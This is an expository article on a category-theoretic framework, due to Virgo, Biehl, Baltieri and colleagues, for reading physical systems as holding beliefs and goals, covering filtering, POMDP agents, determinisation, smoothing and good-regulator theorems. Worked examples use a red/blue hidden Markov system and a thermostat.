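Virgo and colleagues expected approximate inference to have its own consistency equations, but did not give one. They looked for one in the free energy principle, Karl Friston's theory that the internal states of brains and other systems encode approximate beliefs about the outside world. They found a counterpart of ψ there but could not say whether it obeys a consistency equation. In Friston's theory, the model comes from the long-run statistics of the actual environment, so those statistics must be stable. The 2021 framework does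 not need this assumption because it separates the model from the environment. Friston notes in *The Physics of 'As If'* that the foundational papers on the free energy principle also often use phrases such as "as if" and "appears to".

### Goals and actions

An interpretation map describes a system that draws conclusions but does not act on them. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) extends the framework to goals. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem with a hidden state. At each step the agent chooses an action, which may affect the hidden state, then receives an observation. A reward depends on the hidden state and the action. The aim is to maximise the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The best action depends only on the current belief about the hidden state.

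Biehl and Virgo consider devices whose current state determines their output. Such a device solves a POMDP, in their definition, if two conditions hold:

- its states can be read as beliefs that update by Bayes' rule, taking into account the effect of its own actions;
- its output in every state is the optimal action for the belief which that state stands for.

They propose calling the device and such a POMDP together an agent. They prove that every such agent's beliefs follow the standard POMDP update whenever an observation is subjectively possible. The device never observes its rewards, which exist only in the interpretation.

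Suppose a device tracks the red/blue system and guesses the hidden state before each signal. If every correct guess earns one point, the best policy is to guess state 1 whenever the belief p in that state exceeds 0.5, since guessing does not affect the system. A device that guesses state 1 only when p exceeds 0.75 is not optimal for this goal, but it is optimal if a correct guess of state 2 earns three points, because p > 3(1 − p) only when p > 0.75. The threshold determines the ratio of the two rewards but not their size, so the device's goal is not unique either.

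In Biehl and Virgo's example, taken from a 1978 paper by Sondik, the device's actions affect the hidden state. There are two possible hidden states, and the device stores its belief in one of them as a number between 0 and 1. It switches action at 0.1188.

Dennett recommends the intentional stance when it improves predictions of a system's behaviour. Biehl and Virgo instead ask whether the interpretation is consistent with the system's physical dynamics. They assume the dynamics are fully known, which they call a strong assumption. Their definition also requires exact Bayesian updating, so the problem with finite computers remains.

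### Choosing between interpretations

The main published criticism comes from the same group of researchers. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) call the 2021 conditions for an interpretation "relatively weak, at least in formal terms". Their own framework attributes beliefs and goals from a system's observable behaviour instead of its internal states, but it has a similar problem. They proved that every deterministic behaviour is the unique best way to achieve some goal in some environment, because one can always choose an environment in which any departure from that behaviour makes success impossible. Optimal behaviour alone therefore cannot distinguish agents from other systems.

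McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet say which attributions are better or more natural, so their account does not capture Dennett's point that the intentional stance is far more useful for some systems than for others. They suspect that the answer depends on limits on memory and other resources. The 2021 paper mentions that a designer's intention or a history of natural selection, both of which lie outside the device's dynamics, might also decide between interpretations.

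Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, defend the observer's role by arguing that the observer chooses the interpretation, but the patterns in the dynamics that make it possible are real properties of the system. This answers the worry that interpretations are arbitrary, but does not give a way to rank them.

Goals can also change which belief updates are correct. McGregor and colleagues consider an agent that only needs to succeed once. With probability 0.9 it succeeds at the first step and enters environment X, where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it fails and enters environment Y, where it needs action B to succeed. The agent cannot tell which environment it is in, but its best choice is B, because in X it has already succeeded and its action no longer matters. An observer who explains this choice by the agent's chance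 of future success must treat the agent as if it were certain of Y, although Bayes' rule gives Y probability 0.1. McGregor and colleagues call updating on the assumption that success has not yet occurred "value-laden filtering". They also show that ordinary filtering works if one redefines the goal so that success can occur at most once.

None of these frameworks distinguishes between beliefs that are true in exactly the same circumstances. McGregor and colleagues give the example of a person who believes that a jar holds seven biscuits but does not believe that the biscuit count squared is 49. Distributions over the count cannot express this difference, so an interpretation map cannot either.

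## Behaviours, determinisation and categorical systems theory

An outside observer sees only a machine's inputs and outputs, so they cannot distinguish two states that lead to the same outputs. Virgo showed that, for any choice of inputs and outputs, Dist contains a unifilar machine whose states are the observable behaviours themselves.

### The machine of all behaviours

For each n, a behaviour assigns a distribution over the first n outputs to every sequence of n − 1 inputs. There is one more output than input because a comb machine gives its first output before it receives any input. Marginalising out the last output must give the distribution assigned to the input sequence without its last input. This makes the behaviour causal, since each output can depend only on earlier inputs.

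These behaviours are the states of the terminal unifilar machine, which means that every unifilar machine has exactly one map into it. In state p, the terminal machine draws an output o from p₁, the distribution over the first output. After receiving input i, it moves to the behaviour p′ given by

p′(later outputs | later inputs) = p(o, later outputs | i, later inputs) / p₁(o).

This is Bayes' rule applied to whole futures instead of hidden states. As usual, the next state is arbitrary if o has probability zero.

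The map into the terminal machine is unique because it must preserve outputs and updates. By induction, a state and its image give the same probability to every output sequence, so the image must be the behaviour that the state generates. The map therefore merges states with the same behaviour, which is also how the ε-transducer groups pasts. In the two-coin reading of the counter, for example, it merges (3, 1) and (4, 2). In the red/blue belief machine it merges no states, because different beliefs give different probabilities for the next colour.

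The adjunction also gives a way to average behaviours. An equal mixture of "always red" and "always blue" becomes the behaviour that picks a colour once and repeats it forever. After a single red, it becomes "always red".

BorelStoch does not always have a terminal machine. Virgo's counterexample uses Mealy machines with real-valued inputs and binary outputs. If such a machine has a single state, its output depends only on the current input, so the machine amounts to a measurable function from the real line to [0, 1]. A terminal machine would need a measurable space that includes all these functions, and no such space exists.

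Virgo conjectures that terminal machines exist in BorelStoch when the set of inputs is finite or countable. In that case, there are only countably many finite input sequences, so a behaviour is a countable list of distributions. Such lists form a standard Borel space, which removes the obstacle in the counterexample.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo use the same update, which they call "evolution", in *Formalising the Intentional Stance 2* (2025). They treat goals and beliefs coinductively, meaning that they describe a behaviour by its first step and the behaviour that remains afterwards.

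### Determinisation in general

The belief machine resembles the powerset construction, a much older method from automata theory. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states for the same input. The powerset construction makes it deterministic by tracking the set of all states it could be in. Virgo noted the resemblance in 2023 but left the exact relationship for future work. Baltieri and Virgo worked it out in 2026, using a general form of determinisation due to Silva, Bonchi, Bonsangue and Rutten.

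The general form describes machines as coalgebras. A coalgebra is a set S with a map from S to F(S), where F(S) is the set of things a machine with states S can do in one step. For a deterministic Moore machine, an element of F(S) consists of an output and, for every input, a next state.

Branching enters through a monad T, which sends S to a set T(S) of collections of states and includes a rule for flattening a collection of collections. T(S) might be the finite subsets of S or the finitely supported distributions on S. A branching machine is then a map f from S to F(T(S)). Determinising it requires a rule ξ that combines a collection of one-step behaviours into one. The new machine has the collections T(S) as its states. Its update applies f to every state in the current collection and combines the results with ξ:

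f♯ = ξ ∘ T(f).

The powerset construction is the case where T(S) consists of finite subsets and ξ takes unions. Other choices of F and ξ give other machines, even for the same T.

### Why the Moore construction does not condition

In the Moore version for distributions, each step of the machine has a distribution over outputs and, separately, a distribution over next states for each input. The rule ξ averages these two parts separately, which is why this construction left the red/blue belief at 0.5 whatever the colour.

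The resulting machine correctly gives the distribution of the current output after a sequence of inputs, but it does not use any of the outputs in between. This suits Michael Rabin's probabilistic automata, where the only output of interest is whether the automaton accepts a word after reading all of it.

A planner who watches every output also needs the joint probabilities of outputs at different times. The red/blue system, started with equal probabilities, emits red with probability 0.55 at each step. A memoryless source that emits red with the same probability has the same behaviour in the Moore sense. But the probability of two reds in a row is 0.3525 for the red/blue system and 0.3025 for the memoryless source.

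### Monads with support

The solution is to keep the output and next state together, so Baltieri and Virgo switch to Mealy machines. They also require T to be a monad with support. For each p in T(X), such a monad specifies a subset supp(p) of X. It also has a one-to-one correspondence between the elements of T(X × Y) and pairs consisting of

- a marginal p in T(X),
- an element of T(Y) for each x in supp(p).

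For distributions, the support is the set of outcomes with positive probability, and the correspondence splits a joint distribution into a marginal and its conditionals.

Nonempty finite sets also work. If an observer of the Golden Mean Process knows only that the state is A or B, the union of the possible next states is again {A, B}. Conditioning on the output narrows this to {B} after a 0 and {A} after a 1. The correspondence would fail if empty sets were allowed, because a set of pairs cannot record an x that has no y.

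Let each element of F(S) specify, for every input, a marginal over outputs and one next state for each output in the marginal's support. Coalgebras of F are unifilar Mealy machines. Replacing each next state with a distribution over next states gives F(T(S)), whose coalgebras are the ordinary stochastic Mealy machines. The rule ξ turns each one-step behaviour into a joint distribution, averages these distributions, and splits the average into a marginal and conditionals.

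For the red/blue system, the joint probabilities are as follows.

| | Red, next 1 | Red, next 2 | Blue, next 1 | Blue, next 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From state 1 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| From state 2 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.325 |

Splitting the bottom row gives the beliefs 0.682 after red and 0.278 after blue. The order of the steps matters. Conditioning within each row first gives state 1 probability 0.9 or 0.1 after red, and averaging these with the old weights gives 0.5, but the old weights don't take into account that red is evidence for state 1.

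Baltieri and Virgo's main theorem is that, for finitely supported distributions, this determinisation is exactly unifilarisation. The proof follows the calculation above. The behaviours of the new machines are the causal ones, except that a Mealy machine receives its input first, so n inputs determine a distribution over n outputs.

This answers the 2023 question for distributions on sets, but not for measure-theoretic probability. A normal distribution gives each point probability zero, so it has no set of possible outcomes in the sense the definition requires. Baltieri and Virgo do not know whether strong representability is strictly more general than having a monad with support, or whether a common generalisation exists. Their theorem also only constructs the machines and does not rederive the adjunction.

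Mayuko Kori and Kazuki Watanabe published a different coalgebraic account in 2026, which combines ordinary determinisation with a separate "belief decomposition" step. Baltieri and Virgo don't need a separate step because ξ already includes the splitting.

### Other categorical treatments of filtering

The hidden Markov models of Fritz and colleagues are more general than Virgo's in that their kernels may change over time, but less general in that the system has no inputs and the observation and the next state come from separate kernels. If one records only which transitions are possible, their models are nondeterministic automata with outputs in which every state has at least one successor. Fritz and colleagues describe Virgo's work as complementary to theirs, since they develop the algorithms and he studies the maps between models.

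Bayesian lenses are another closely related construction. A lens is a pair of maps in opposite directions, where the backward map can also use the forward map's input. In a Bayesian lens, the forward map is a kernel that predicts observations, and the backward map takes a prior and an observation to a posterior. Toby St Clere Smithe showed in 2020 that such lenses compose, so one can invert a multi-stage process one stage at a time. According to Virgo, B(κ) contains the same data as a Bayesian lens, but unifilar machines in general do not seem to compose like lenses. He left the precise relationship open.

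Composition is also central to David Jaz Myers's categorical systems theory, which studies how to wire systems together and how to map one system to another. Myers uses deterministic readouts, the remedy for Moore machines mentioned earlier. Wang, in *Nondeterministic behaviors in the double operadic theory of systems*, points out a problem with trajectories in the theory's nondeterministic examples. A separate distribution for each time does not determine the probability of an event such as "the state is never the same twice in a row". In the red/blue system started at 50:50, each state has probability 0.5 at every time, but the probability of a switch at a given step is 0.1. It would be 0.5 if successive states were independent.

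Wang therefore defines trajectories through joint distributions over all times up to the present. Wang constructs the joint distribution of two connected systems by assuming that they are independent given what they share, which requires a Markov category with conditionals. Updates may be random, but the channels between systems must be deterministic. Readouts are deterministic too, so a belief machine would have to store its next colour in its state to fit this framework. Wang's approach also gives up identity maps for one of the two kinds of composition.

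### Smoothing

Unlike filtering, which uses only the observations so far, smoothing uses later observations to revise beliefs about earlier states. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor conjectured in 2021 that smoothing would need a lens-like structure. Schauer, van der Meulen and Wang (2026), in *Compositionality in algorithms for smoothing*, found such a structure in one family of algorithms.

Suppose the red/blue system emits red and then blue. Given only the red, the probability that the first state was 1 is 0.727. Smoothing revises this by working backwards from the blue. State 1 emits blue with probability 0.2, and state 2 with probability 0.7. Since the state may switch between outputs, the probability that the second output is blue is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.25 if the first state was 1, and 0.65 if it was 2. Multiplying these by each state's probability of emitting red gives 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2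 and 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195, so the smoothed probability that the first state was 1 is 0.2/0.395 = 0.506.

A forward pass then samples the states, using transition probabilities that account for the later observations. The chance of staying in state 1 falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.2/0.25 = 0.72. The forward pass depends on the numbers that the backward pass computed, and lenses describe this two-way flow of data. Schauer and colleagues use optics, a generalisation of lenses, but the two coincide in their setting.

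The backward pass is often too hard to compute exactly. In that case the algorithm, called Backward Filtering Forward Guiding, uses simpler kernels for the backward pass and corrects the error by weighting the samples. Schauer and colleagues proved that combining two successive steps into one before applying the algorithm gives the same optic as applying it to each step and composing the results. For example, if a sensor misses one colour in the red/blue system, one can replace the two switching steps around the gap with a single step that switches with probability 0.18.

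They proved a corresponding but weaker result for processes that run in parallel, and only for the case where the backward pass uses the true kernels. With approximate kernels, each process picks up weights from the other. They conjecture that no other choice of maps avoids this, although the extra weights cancel in typical uses of the algorithm.

These results fit the 2021 conjecture but do not show that smoothing needs lenses. Fritz and colleagues derive recursive smoothers from conditionals alone, including the standard forward-backward algorithm for finite hidden Markov models.

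### Controllers and internal models

Two papers from 2025 apply interpretation maps to the old idea in cybernetics that whatever controls a system must be a model of it. Both replace probabilities with sets of possibilities, so a belief is the set of states the hidden system might be in.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, start from a result in control theory about a controller, the plant it controls and an environment that disturbs the plant. In the version they study, W. Murray Wonham and a co-author, Hepburn, make four assumptions:

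- the environment evolves on its own, and the controller observes the full state of the plant;
- from any starting point, the whole system eventually reaches a set of target states and stays there;
- once it is there, the controller no longer reacts to the plant;
- in this final regime, the state of the environment determines the state of everything else.

In this setting, a model is a map from one system's states onto another's that respects the updates of both. The first three assumptions imply that the controller models the whole system, including the controller itself, in its final regime. Together with the fourth, they imply that the controller models the environment. Baltieri and colleagues find the fourth assumption hard to motivate. The third is also strong, since a controller that must keep correcting for noise violates it.

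Their main theorem is that every such model of a system without inputs gives a filtering interpretation. Suppose the environment cycles through states 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the controller alternates between "even" and "odd" in step with it. The controller's state "even" stands for the belief that the environment is in state 0 or 2, and "odd" for the belief that it is in state 1 or 3. The hidden-state model in this interpretation is less precise than the environment itself. It allows state 0 to lead to either 1 or 3, because the controller cannot tell these apart.

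This is a very limited form of filtering. The controller's beliefs change over time but never depend on an observation, and the beliefs attached to different states never overlap. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that interpretation maps give a more general notion of model than the one in control theory.

The paper on embodied agents drops most of these assumptions. Virgo and colleagues consider a deterministic agent that acts on a deterministic environment and receives sensor readings from it. An observer chooses a "good set" of combined states of the agent and environment. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a nonempty subset R that the combined system never leaves once inside. Given R, the agent's belief when it is in state x is the set of environment states y for which (x, y) is in R.

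A thermostat, for example, raises the temperature by one degree per step when it is on, and the temperature falls by one degree per step when it is off. After each change, the sensor reports whether the temperature is at least 21, and the thermostat turns off if so and on if not. The good set contains all temperatures from 19 to 22. One possible R pairs "on" with 19 and 20, and "off" with 21 and 22. The state "on" then stands for the belief that the temperature is 19 or 20.

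If the thermostat is on and the sensor reports less than 21, the temperature must now be exactly 20. But the thermostat stays on, and "on" still stands for 19 or 20. Virgo and colleagues allow this kind of forgetting. The new belief must contain every state that the old belief and the sensor reading leave possible, but it may contain others. This relaxes the exact equation of the 2021 framework, so a device with few states can hold coarse beliefs about a complicated environment. They say it is not obvious how to extend the result to random systems.

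With this definition, the beliefs update consistently exactly when the combined system never leaves R, because both conditions mean that if y is possible in agent state x, the next environment state is possible in the next agent state. Every good regulator can therefore be interpreted as having a model of its environment and believing at every step that its goal is met. The result also covers an organism that regulates only its own body, since the good set can refer to the agent's own state.

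The interpretation depends on the choice of R. Adding "on" at 21 and "off" at 20 to the thermostat's R gives another valid set but makes the beliefs vaguer. The model can also be trivial, as with a doorstop. It has one state and does its job by being there, so the theorem assigns it a single belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues doubt that this interpretation is worth taking seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs would change with the evidence.

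Biehl, Baltieri and Virgo have an active project called "Combining Physical and Intentional Stance for Safe AI". The British research agency ARIA lists it in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, among 15 small projects on verifying, understanding and controlling AI systems.
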